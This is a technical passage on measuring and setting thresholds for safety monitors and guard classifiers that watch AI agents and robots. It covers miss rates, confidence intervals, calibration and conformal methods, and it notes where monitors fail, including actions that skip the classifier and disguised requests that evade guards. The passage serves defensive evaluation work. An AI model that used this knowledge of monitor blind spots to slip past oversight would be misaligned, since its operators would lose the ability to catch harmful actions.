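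Stratification helps more when the classifier's score indicates where the misses are. In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), stratification cut the spread of a recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, also sampled uncertain classifications more heavily within each group. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, their estimate had about a ninth of the mean squared error of simple random sampling, but most gains on other data were much smaller. Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit on real hospital records. A classifier that is confidently wrong gives its misses low scores, and this kind of sampling selects low-scoring cases at the lowest rate.

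Even a correct method of estimating the miss rate can give a wide range of results when the sample is small. Tang and colleagues had the full records of 2,503 cancer patients, so they knew that their algorithm missed 37% of recurrences within three years. They then repeatedly simulated reviewing only 125 of the patients it had not flagged. In 95% of these simulations, the estimated miss rate fell between 13% and 55%. Small samples also tend to make a classifier look better than it is. In one example in Webber's *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), the true recall was 0.25 but the estimates averaged 0.31.

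### Intervals for small numbers

A miss rate based on a few dozen dangerous cases needs a confidence interval. The textbook formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for samples this small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that it gives an interval of zero width when the sample contains no errors, as if it were certain that the classifier never errs. In their simulations with 100 cases, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

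They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settles on Wilson for yes-or-no results. For k misses in n cases and z = 1.96, it is

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4).

The first term is roughly the miss rate after adding two imaginary misses and two imaginary hits, which pulls extreme rates toward 50%. For nine misses in 52 cases, the observed rate is 17% and the interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The trigger could plausibly be missing as few as one danger in eleven or as many as almost a third.

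When a test finds no misses, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit on the miss rate. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 52 dangerous cases without a miss are still compatible with a miss rate of almost 6%. *SemReuse* (2026) uses the exact version of this calculation to plan audits. Showing with 95% confidence that a miss rate is below 1% takes 299 dangerous cases without a miss.

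The rule also shows how uncertain the miss rate in the worked example is. Reviewers found nothing dangerous among 500 low-scoring actions, but the rate of dangerous actions in that group could still be as high as 0.6%. Across 90,000 actions, that could mean 540 misses and an overall miss rate as high as 87% instead of 34%. To bring the limit down to 30 hidden misses, reviewers would have to check 9,000 low-scoring actions and find nothing dangerous.

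All these formulas assume independent cases. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) shows that intervals need adjusting when several texts come from the same person, and the same holds for several actions from one session. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (s − 1)r, where s is the number of cases per session and r is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 dangerous actions from 20 sessions (s = 5) are equivalent to about 33 independent cases.

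Confidence intervals for miss and false alarm rates do not account for the possibility that the test cases differ from the cases the classifier handles in use. Guerin and colleagues stress that treating a test set as representative of operating conditions needs strong justification.

### Measuring coverage separately

To measure coverage, evaluators need a list of dangerous episodes from a source other than the classifier's own inputs, such as incident reports or staged attacks on the whole system. They can then check the classifier's log for each dangerous action. If the log contains 45 of 50, coverage is 90%, with a Wilson interval from 79% to 96%.

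Evaluators can often tell from a system's design which actions skip the classifier, and can sample those actions as an additional group when looking for misses. In Anthropic's coding agent, for example, file reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, as do commands that match a user's own permission rules.

A classifier can also receive a dangerous action without the evidence needed to recognize it. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a language model that judged customer-service agents only by their outcome. In 200 of the faulty runs, the fault left the final reply unchanged, so the judge received the same input as in the faultless version. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault, because it flagged many faultless replies too. A judge given the individual steps flagged all 200 and none of 100 faultless runs.

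### Counting only timely alarms

Ng and colleagues' endoscope model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.977, but its alarms caught only 15.9% of retreats within the half-second window. The area summarizes performance across all thresholds, whereas an alarm required the score to stay above one threshold for five readings in a row.

The miss rate that matters for safety is the share of dangerous episodes in which the classifier, at the threshold in use, raises no alarm within the time budget. Gu and colleagues measure something close to this for software agents. They mark the last step at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm, and count every dangerous run not stopped by then as a miss. By this measure, their larger monitor missed 21.7% of dangerous runs and flagged 25.2% of harmless ones. Another monitor, ShieldAgent, missed 4.7% of dangerous runs but flagged 65.3% of harmless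 ones.

Felicia and colleagues also give no credit for alarms raised before the agent does anything wrong. A guard built from 847 text patterns flagged 86% of dangerous runs, but only 23% of those alarms came between the first harmful step and three steps later. This gives a timely detection rate of 20%, compared with 85% for a language-model judge. On average, the pattern guard fired five steps too early, and it also flagged 78% of harmless runs.

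A premature alarm may still prevent harm by ending the run, but only by luck, as a comparison with the harmless twin usually shows. The fixed three-step window is also flawed, because if the first harmful step deletes a database, an alarm two steps later counts as timely but is too late to prevent the loss. The window should therefore end early enough for the intervention to finish within the time budget.

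Even a timely alarm may not prevent an error. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), which tests AI assistants on simulated users, reports detection and prevention separately. An error counts as prevented only if the user accepts the warning and changes course before the point of no return.

### A checklist for someone else's error rate

- Find the unit. Convert a rate per action into a rate per episode or hour before judging it.
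- Find the number of dangerous cases behind the miss rate and calculate the Wilson interval, or 3/n if there were no misses. Count sessions as well as actions.
- Check where the dangerous cases came from, and whether the test included harmless cases that resemble them.
- Check who labeled the cases, whether they knew the trigger's verdict, and whether the trigger uses the same rules as the labels.
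- Look for a random sample of cases without an alarm. If there is none and the cases come from live traffic, the report can support a precision figure but not a miss rate.
- If reviewers sampled some groups more heavily than others, check that the results are weighted.
- Make sure that the miss rate and the false-alarm rate belong to the same threshold, and that it is the one in use.
- Ask how late an alarm could come and still count as a hit, and compare that with the time budget.
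- List the dangerous actions that never reach the classifier. If the report gives no coverage figure, its miss rate applies only to the cases that do.

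## Setting the threshold from base rates, costs and calibrated scores

Miss rates and false-alarm rates describe a classifier at a given threshold. Choosing the threshold also requires estimating how common the danger is and how much harm each kind of error does.

### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate. Of all cases, a share b × r are dangerous and raise an alarm, and a share (1 − b) × f are harmless and raise one anyway. Bayes' rule then gives

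precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the trigger catches 90% of dangerous actions, and its false-alarm rate is 0.4%. A million actions then produce 90 correct alarms and about 4,000 false ones, so precision is 2.2%.

Perfect recall would raise precision only to 2.4%. Halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double precision, to 4.3%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half of the alarms to be correct. An alarm is still strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds of danger by r/f = 225, but those odds start at 1 to 9,999.

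*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic statement of this argument, applied to software that watches computer systems for break-ins. Its example is a site with a couple of dozen users whose machines write a million log records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be correct. At the same false-alarm rate but with 70% recall, precision would be 58%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be about 2% even with perfect recall.

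Axelsson assumed that a single security officer, probably with other duties, would have to investigate the alarms. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false. Nobody had run such studies in computer security, so Axelsson was extrapolating. Loss of faith also matters less when no person has to read the alarms.

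### How false alarms add up

If checks are independent and each check of a harmless action has probability f of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in n such checks is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When f is 0.4%, that chance is 55% for a session of 200 checks.

| Checks per session | f = 0.4% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 18% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 55% | 18% | 2% |
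| 1,000 | 98% | 63% | 10% |

If errors are independent, the trigger would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.026% per check to disturb no more than 5% of harmless 200-check sessions. At a rate of 0.4% per check, these sessions average 0.8 false alarms each. Clustered errors would leave that average unchanged but concentrate the false alarms in fewer sessions.

Filters that check an answer repeatedly while the model writes it have the same problem. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested a small filter that rereads the answer after every sentence and stops it as soon as the score reaches 0.5. The filter stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones.

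### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the case at hand is dangerous, C the cost of a false alarm, and B the net benefit of a correct intervention, meaning the harm it prevents minus what the intervention itself costs. Intervening gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile if p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + B).

The rule comes from medicine, where doctors must often decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *Threshold analysis* (2017) traces it to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer and extends it to treatments that sometimes fail.

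Interventions sometimes fail too. Suppose a dangerous action does $1,000 of harm and a timely intervention prevents it 90% of the time, for an expected saving of $900. Refusing the action costs $1 for the retry, so B is $899 and the threshold is 1/900, or 0.11%. Ending the whole session costs $50 in lost work, so B is $850 and the threshold is 50/900, or 5.6%. If half of the correct alarms came too late, the expected saving would fall to $450 and both thresholds would double. A slow trigger should therefore have a higher threshold, unless a milder intervention is available.

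The trigger with a precision of 2.2% falls between these two thresholds. Over a million actions, using it to refuse actions gains about $77,000, while using it to end sessions loses about $124,000. The base-rate argument alone therefore cannot show that a trigger is useless.

If precision exceeds the cost threshold, C / (C + B), the trigger is better than no trigger. The alarm threshold may still be in the wrong place, because precision is an average over all alarms, including the most obvious ones. At the best alarm threshold, the least suspicious case that still raises an alarm has a probability of danger equal to C / (C + B).

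Costs can also differ from case to case. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank screening card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 and refusing a legitimate one costs $20. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%. An agent's trigger could likewise have a lower threshold for deleting a database than for deleting a temporary file.

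Elkan warns that all costs and benefits must use the same baseline, and recommends the situation just before the decision. Without a shared baseline, it is easy to count a prevented loss twice, as a benefit of intervening and as a cost of not intervening, which would roughly halve the threshold.

It is also easy to leave out the option of having no trigger. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compares language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and proposes choosing between them by

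cost = (1 − b) × false-alarm rate + b × λ × miss rate,

where λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. When harmful content is rare, this favors a model called OLMo-2-7B, which flags only 9.8% of harmless items but misses 54.1% of harmful ones. If 1% of content is harmful and both errors cost the same, OLMo's cost is 0.10 per item. But flagging nothing at all would cost only 0.01. OLMo becomes worth running only when a miss is at least 21 times as bad as a false alarm.

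B is the hardest quantity to estimate because it depends on how the system responds to being stopped. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that interventions based on calibrated scores can still make agents perform worse.

### False-alarm budgets and reviewer capacity

Many operators never estimate costs. Some limit false alarms to a fixed share of harmless cases, such as 1%. With 1,000 harmless cases sorted by score, they set the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. This requires neither dangerous cases nor calibrated scores, and conformal methods can guarantee that the false-alarm rate stays within the limit. Other operators set the threshold by how many alarms their reviewers can handle. If reviewers can check 100 cases a day, they get the 100 with the highest scores.

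| Rule | What it needs | What it keeps fixed | If danger becomes more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rule | Costs and calibrated scores | The lowest probability that justifies an alarm | More alarms |
| False-alarm budget | A sample of harmless cases | The share of harmless cases disrupted | More alarms, and a larger share of them correct |
| Reviewer capacity | Scores that rank cases well | The number of alarms | The same number of alarms, so more misses |

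The capacity rule is the riskiest of these during an attack, because it raises the alarm threshold just when there are more harmful cases to catch. It also wastes effort in quiet periods, when reviewers work through 100 cases even if all of them are harmless.

Both shortcuts imply a judgment about how harmful each kind of error is, which the cost rule can recover. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on medical tests, describes a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. If 2% of the cases just above a trigger's threshold are dangerous, its operator is treating a miss as 49 times as harmful as a false alarm. An operator who thinks that ratio is clearly wrong should move the threshold.

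A trigger can also send intermediate cases to a person for review. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for a similar choice in medicine. Doctors should do nothing below the lower threshold, order a test between the two, and treat above the upper one. If a review costs R and the reviewer is always right and fast enough, review is better than ignoring the case when p × B > R, and better than intervening automatically when (1 − p) × C > R. With a $2 review and the $50 session, a person should review every case with a probability of danger between 0.24% and 96%. For the $1 retry, review is never worthwhile, because it costs more than the false alarm it would prevent.

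Some guard models, which are language models trained to flag harmful text, are good at identifying the cases they are likely to get wrong. The filter Na tested had an error rate of 17.2% on all cases, but 5.5% on the half in which it was most confident. In Hu's test, OLMo's error rate on its most confident half was 24.7%. Few operators could send the other half of their traffic to reviewers, though, and reviewers who see only uncertain cases will miss any danger that the classifier confidently scored as harmless.

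### What makes a score calibrated

The cost rule works only if the operator can read the score as a probability. For a trigger, this means that about 80% of cases with a score of 0.8 are dangerous. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that large neural networks often fail a similar test even when they are accurate. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. This confidence carries over to new cases, where the network makes more mistakes.

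A reliability diagram shows the problem. One divides the cases into bins by score and plots the share of dangerous cases in each bin against the bin's average score. For a calibrated classifier, the points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Here is a made-up example with 10,000 cases:

| Score | Cases | Average score | Share dangerous | Gap |
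|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 9,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 900 | 0.25 | 20% | 0.05 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 100 | 0.95 | 45% | 0.50 |

The ECE is 0.9 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0095, or about 1%, so the scores are well calibrated on average. But a trigger with a threshold of 0.9 acts only on the cases in the bottom row, and more than half of those are harmless. If the costs justify intervening only above a probability of 60%, the trigger does more harm than good. This problem barely affects the ECE because the bottom row contains only 1% of the cases. When dangers are rare, nearly all cases have low scores, so the average depends little on the high scores that trigger interventions.

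The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, would reveal the problem here. But it is unreliable when a bin contains few cases, as high-score bins often do.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for danger, 0 for no danger). Unlike the ECE, it also improves when a classifier separates dangerous cases from harmless ones. A classifier that gave all 10,000 cases the base rate of 3.15% would have an ECE of zero but be useless as a trigger. Its Brier score would be 0.031, slightly worse than the 0.029 of the classifier in the table (if every case has its bin's average score). The difference is small because harmless cases dominate the Brier score too.

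Most studies of guard models measure whether the model's confidence in its chosen label matches how often that label is right. This measure pools confidence in "safe" with confidence in "unsafe", but a trigger depends mainly on the latter.

### Three ways to recalibrate scores

Recalibration corrects a classifier's scores without changing the classifier. It learns the correction from a calibration set, which is labeled data held out from training. The first two methods below work on the log-odds of the score, ln(s / (1 − s)), which neural networks usually compute before they produce a probability.

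**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds of every score by one number, the temperature T, and converts the results back into probabilities. A temperature above 1 moves scores toward 0.5. To find T, one picks the value that makes the true labels in the calibration set most probable. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to a 1958 paper by Cox and prove that a single best value exists if the classifier makes at least one error on the calibration set. If it makes none, perhaps because the set is too small, the best temperature is zero and every score becomes 0 or 1. They suggest preventing this by keeping the temperature at 1 or above.

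**Platt scaling** multiplies the log-odds by a number a and adds a number b, both fitted in the same way. Temperature scaling is the special case in which b is zero. Adding b lets Platt scaling correct a classifier that consistently overestimates danger.

**Isotonic regression** fits a step function without assuming a formula for the curve. It starts with the observed share of dangerous cases at each score. Wherever a higher score has a lower share than the one before it, the method merges the two groups and gives both their combined share. It repeats this until the share never falls as the score rises.

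Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 calibration cases, with 200 each at log-odds of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The best temperature is about 2.4, and the best Platt values are about a = 0.5 and b = −1.

| Original score | Actually dangerous | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9 of 200 (4.5%) | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| 0.12 | 36 of 200 (18%) | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.165 |
| 0.50 | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.165 |
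| 0.88 | 112 of 200 (56%) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.98 | 146 of 200 (73%) | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

For the top group, Platt scaling multiplies 4 by 0.5 and subtracts 1, which gives log-odds of 1 and a probability of 0.73. Temperature scaling improves the high scores but makes the low ones worse, because it can only move scores toward or away from 0.5. The average gap falls from 0.20 to 0.17 with temperature scaling, to 0.05 with Platt scaling and to below 0.01 with isotonic regression. The isotonic result is overly optimistic because a step function can fit noise in the data. With few dangerous cases, Platt scaling is usually the safer choice.

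Temperature scaling and Platt scaling (with a positive a) keep cases in the same order, and isotonic regression changes the order only by creating ties. The ROC curve therefore stays the same, apart from points lost to ties. If the threshold moves along with the scores, the same cases raise alarms as before calibration.

### A score of 0.99 can mean a probability of 1%

Calibration holds only for a particular base rate. Elkan derives how to convert a probability from one base rate to another. The conversion is easiest in odds, where the new odds equal the score's odds times the odds of danger at the new base rate, divided by the odds of danger at the old one. In a test set where half the cases are dangerous, a calibrated score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. If one case in 10,000 is dangerous when the classifier is deployed, the same score means odds of 99 to 9,999, a probability of about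 1%.

A case would need a score of 0.9983 on the balanced scale to reach the 5.6% probability that justifies ending a session. The difference between 0.99 and 0.9983 is therefore more important than the difference between 0.5 and 0.9, though most calibration measures put 0.99 and 0.9983 in the same bin.

In log-odds, the conversion subtracts 9.2 from every score. Platt scaling can do this through its intercept b, but temperature scaling can't because it only multiplies the log-odds by a constant. The formula assumes that only the proportions of dangerous and harmless cases change, and that each kind still resembles its counterpart in the test set. This is doubtful for the harmless cases, because benchmarks often include deliberately difficult harmless examples. If enough labeled cases from real traffic are available, they are a better basis than the formula.

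### How well calibrated guard models are

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets and found that they tended to be overconfident. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for user requests and 11.4% for model answers, and several models made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. On requests disguised to get past safety measures, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

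Calibration also depended on which chatbot's answers the guard was classifying. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on answers from one chatbot and 39.4% on answers from another. An operator who replaces the chatbot's model may therefore need to recalibrate the guard.

Temperature scaling helped little in that study. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one small dataset and used it on all the others because operators often lack labeled data. The average ECE for user requests changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. On model answers, the average ECE of the best-calibrated guard rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

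Later results are better, at least when the calibration data resemble the test data. Hu fitted temperatures for six general-purpose language models on half of the benchmark items and tested them on the other half. The ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so all six models had been overconfident. A single temperature reduced the ECE of Na's filter from 4.3% to 1.5%. The contrast with the 2024 study suggests that a correction learned on one kind of text should not be trusted on another.

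Training can also improve calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards to give similar scores to differently worded versions of the same text. This cut the ECE of the Llama Guard models by 35–40% but left it above 0.2. *ProbGuard* (2026) trains a guard to estimate, from the first few tokens of an answer, how likely the answer is to become harmful, and evaluates the guard on how well calibrated these estimates are.

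Even in recent work, a model with a low average calibration error can be a poor trigger for interventions. Of the five models that Hu ranks, OLMo has the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 12.7%, but the highest miss rate. Calibration error can also differ greatly between harmful and harmless items. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, because the model confidently flagged most of the harmless items.

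### What happens in the high-score tail

A trigger with a strict limit on false alarms depends on differences between very high scores, and some classifiers produce hardly any such differences. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared safety classifiers that answer directly with versions that first write out their reasoning. Reasoning generally improved accuracy, but with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, a fine-tuned classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it.

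The reasoning made the classifier almost certain, whether it was right or wrong. In one example, the probability that a harmless request was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. Na found the same pattern in a guard that reasons about images and text. The guard scored 99.8% of cases at practically 0 or 1, and at a false-alarm rate of 1% it kept about a tenth of its recall.

If 3% of harmless cases have the same top score as the real dangers, no threshold can bring the false-alarm rate below 3% without missing those dangers. Recalibration cannot help, because it changes equal scores by the same amount. Chegini and colleagues found that combining the scores from a version that reasons and a version that answers directly kept most of the reasoning version's accuracy and most of the direct version's recall.

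The same problem affects confidence that a model states in words. Hu asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. These ratings had a lower ECE than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, but the probabilities were better at ranking which decisions were likely to be wrong. In tests by Chegini and colleagues, stated confidence caught nothing on several datasets when the false-alarm rate had to stay below 1%. A ten-point scale can be right on average but is too coarse to set a threshold that only 1% of harmless cases exceed.

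*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports the share of all cases that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence, alongside expected calibration error (ECE). Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers in the comparison, did substantially worse on this measure than a guard with a lower ECE. The measure combines confident misses with confident false alarms, so an operator should count them separately.

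To set a single threshold, an operator only needs to know the score at which the probability of danger reaches C / (C + B), so the scores don't have to be calibrated everywhere. The operator can check the threshold by labeling real cases with scores just above and below it. Suppose C / (C + B) is 5.6%, and reviewers find 11 dangerous cases among 200 near the threshold. The observed share is 5.5%, with a Wilson interval from about 3% to 10%, so the threshold is roughly right regardless of the ECE. If they had found 40, the threshold would be too high, and the operator should lower it until about 5.6% of the cases near it are dangerous.

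## Setting thresholds with conformal methods

An operator who wants to keep false alarms under a set limit can choose a threshold by sorting the scores of a sample of harmless episodes. But the sample often contains only a few dozen episodes, and new ones will not have exactly the same scores. Conformal methods correct for this by choosing the threshold so that the average false-alarm rate on new episodes stays within the limit, whatever the classifier and however its scores are distributed. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, sets aside a calibration set that the classifier never trains on.

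### The rank rule and its proof

For a false-alarm limit α, the operator scores n harmless episodes, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses the score at rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 episodes and a limit of 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

The proof needs one assumption, called exchangeability: every ordering of the n calibration episodes and the new harmless episode is equally likely. This holds, for example, if all of them come independently from the same source. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all n + 1 scores. It exceeds the threshold only if its rank is above k, and there are n + 1 − k such ranks, so

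probability of a false alarm = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). In the example, five of the 100 possible ranks are above 95, which gives exactly 5%. Tied scores can only make false alarms rarer.

The "+ 1" accounts for the new episode, and leaving it out matters when n is small. With 20 episodes and a limit of 5%, the rule sets the threshold at the highest score, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1/21, or 4.8%. The plain 95% quantile is the 19th smallest score, which a new harmless episode exceeds 9.5% of the time. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) uses the plain quantile with a few tens of calibration episodes, and accordingly describes its limit as only indicative.

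If the rule gives a rank of n + 1, which no calibration episode has, the threshold must be infinite and the trigger never fires. A finite threshold therefore requires at least 19 harmless episodes for a limit of 5%, 99 for 1%, and 249 for 0.4%.

### How much the actual rate varies

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. Any single set gives a threshold that is somewhat too high or too low. For continuous scores from independent episodes, the resulting false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − k and k. With 99 episodes and a limit of 5%, its standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points. Nine in ten calibration sets give a rate between 2% and 9%, and 44% give a rate above 5%.

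Collecting more data narrows the spread in the false-alarm rate, to 0.7 percentage points with 999 episodes. An operator who cannot collect more can set the threshold at a higher-ranked score. Using the 98th smallest of 99 scores keeps the false-alarm rate below 5% for about 96% of calibration sets. This higher threshold lowers the average false-alarm rate to 2% but causes more misses.

The calibration set must also be free of dangerous episodes. If five of the 99 are unnoticed dangerous episodes with the five highest scores, the 95th smallest score belongs to one of them. The trigger would then hardly ever raise a false alarm, but it would miss any dangerous episode with a lower score.

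### One score per episode

A classifier that runs throughout an episode produces many scores, and a single score above the threshold triggers the intervention. The operator should therefore calibrate on the highest score in each episode. The highest score exceeds the threshold exactly when at least one score does, so the rank rule limits the share of harmless episodes with any false alarm, even though the classifier checks each episode many times.

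Using one number per episode also answers part of a common objection to conformal methods, which is that successive readings from a robot or an agent are strongly correlated and so not exchangeable. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, point out that only whole episodes then have to be exchangeable, so readings within an episode can be correlated in any way. Their monitor smooths the scores over 50 readings and then takes the maximum. The calibration scores must go through the same steps in the same order as the scores in use.

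The conformal guarantee no longer strictly holds when later episodes differ from the calibration set. Ward and colleagues list changing surroundings, operators' habits, worn hardware and drifting sensors as reasons why they may differ. Some conformal methods adjust the threshold as the data change. Episode length can cause the same problem. A session of 200 steps has more chances to reach a high score than one of 50, so a threshold set on short sessions will produce too many false alarms in long ones.

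### Thresholds that change during an episode

A constant threshold has to be above the peaks of nearly all harmless episodes, even if those peaks occur only at certain moments. Suppose a robot's scores average 0.1 at the start of a successful run and 0.6 during a difficult grasp, and 95% of successful runs stay within 0.15 of the average throughout. A constant threshold would have to be about 0.75, while one that follows the average could be 0.25 at the start and 0.75 during the grasp. If a failing robot's score reached 0.4 at the start, only the changing threshold would trigger an alarm.

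A constant threshold is unsuitable for some scores. *SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for robots whose control model takes camera images and natural-language instructions. One version of the detector adds a number between 0 and 1 to the score at every step, so the score can only rise. A constant threshold would have to exceed the final score of most successful runs, and a failing run would take a long time to reach it.

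The changing threshold, often called a conformal band, takes four steps to construct:

1. Divide the harmless calibration episodes into two groups.
2. Use one group to calculate the average score at each time step.
3. For each episode in the other group, find the largest distance between its score and that average at any step.
4. Apply the rank rule to these distances, and add the resulting distance to the average at every step.

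Each episode in the other group again contributes a single number, so the same proof applies, and the limit covers the whole episode. Designers can also widen the band at steps where successful episodes vary more. The main drawback is that only some of the episodes are left for the rank rule. The usual version is also slightly too cautious, because it counts distances below the average even though low scores don't trigger an alarm.

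A simpler approach is to calculate a separate quantile for each step. This gives lower thresholds but limits the false alarm rate only at each step, so the rate over a whole episode can be several times that limit.

Every time-varying threshold assumes that successful episodes follow a similar schedule. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that grasps an object only at the second attempt. The remaining steps then happen later than in the calibration runs, so a successful run can look abnormal.

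### Limiting misses instead

Calibrating on harmless episodes limits the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed detections. A classifier that produced random scores would also meet a 5% limit on false alarms, but it would miss about 95% of dangerous episodes.

To limit misses, the operator needs a calibration set of dangerous episodes. With m episodes and a miss limit β, the threshold is the kth-smallest score, where k is (m + 1)β rounded down, and the trigger raises an alarm at or above it. By the same rank argument, a new dangerous episode scores below the threshold with probability at most β. With 59 dangerous episodes and a limit of 10%, the threshold is the sixth-smallest score. If the operator scores each episode by its highest score up to the last moment when the intervention still works, rather than its highest score overall, the limit also covers late alarms.

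The two limits can conflict. Suppose the false-alarm limit requires a threshold of at least 0.7 and the miss limit requires one of at most 0.6. No threshold satisfies both, so the operator must relax a limit or find a better classifier. If there is enough time for human review, the trigger can instead act automatically above 0.7 and send episodes that score between 0.6 and 0.7 to a person.

Römer and colleagues use no dangerous episodes, because making a robot fail endangers the robot and its surroundings, and because robots can fail in too many ways for any collection to cover. The miss limit holds only for dangers that resemble the ones in the calibration set, so it may not cover an attacker who invents a new method.

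### Limiting harm that comes in degrees

A trigger that stops an agent after one of ten harmful actions has prevented most of the harm, and one that stops it after nine has prevented little. Conformal risk control extends the rank rule to such cases. It works with a loss between 0 and 1, for example the share of a session's harmful actions that the agent completes before the intervention takes effect. The operator calculates this loss for n dangerous calibration sessions at various thresholds, and picks the highest threshold at which

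(sum of the n losses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss in a new dangerous session is then at most α. With 199 calibration sessions and α = 10%, their losses may total at most 19.

The added 1 is the worst possible loss in the new session. An operator who knew that session's actual losses could pick a threshold that kept the average loss over all n + 1 sessions at or below α. If the sessions are exchangeable, the expected loss in the new session would equal the expected value of that average, so it would also be at most α. Assuming a loss of 1 instead can only lower the threshold, which stops the agent earlier or at the same time, so the loss cannot increase.

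That last step fails if the loss also counts false alarms, because lowering the threshold then makes some losses larger. The basic method can therefore limit the harm from slow or missing interventions, but not a total that includes false alarms. If every loss is either 0 or 1, the method gives the same threshold as the rule for misses.

### Averages and subgroups

All these limits are averages over the mix of episodes in the calibration set. If 90% of a robot's episodes involve an easy task with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 10% involve a hard task with a rate of 41%, the overall rate is 5%. The trigger would meet a 5% limit but be nearly unusable for the hard task. Similarly, a trigger that meets a 10% miss limit could miss every instance of an attack that makes up 8% of the dangerous episodes.

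The remedy is to calibrate separately for each group, which gives each its own threshold and guarantee. For a 5% false-alarm limit, every group needs at least 19 harmless episodes, and about 100 to keep the standard deviation of its false-alarm rate near two percentage points. An episode's group must also be known before the threshold is applied. Groups can be defined by task or customer, but usually not by type of attack, which nobody knows in advance. Dividing episodes into more, smaller groups increases the total data needed, and a new task has no episodes to calibrate on.

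### Tests on robots

Ward and colleagues tested their monitor on a two-armed robot that a technician controls remotely to handle cables in a data center. The monitor uses a model trained on successful episodes to predict what the cameras and joint sensors will record next, and the monitor's score is the model's uncertainty. With a limit of 15% on false alarms, they set the threshold on seven harmless episodes, tested it on seven others, and repeated this for 32 random splits. On average, the monitor raised false alarms in 12.1% of harmless episodes and flagged 95.1% of failures, most of which were dropped cables.

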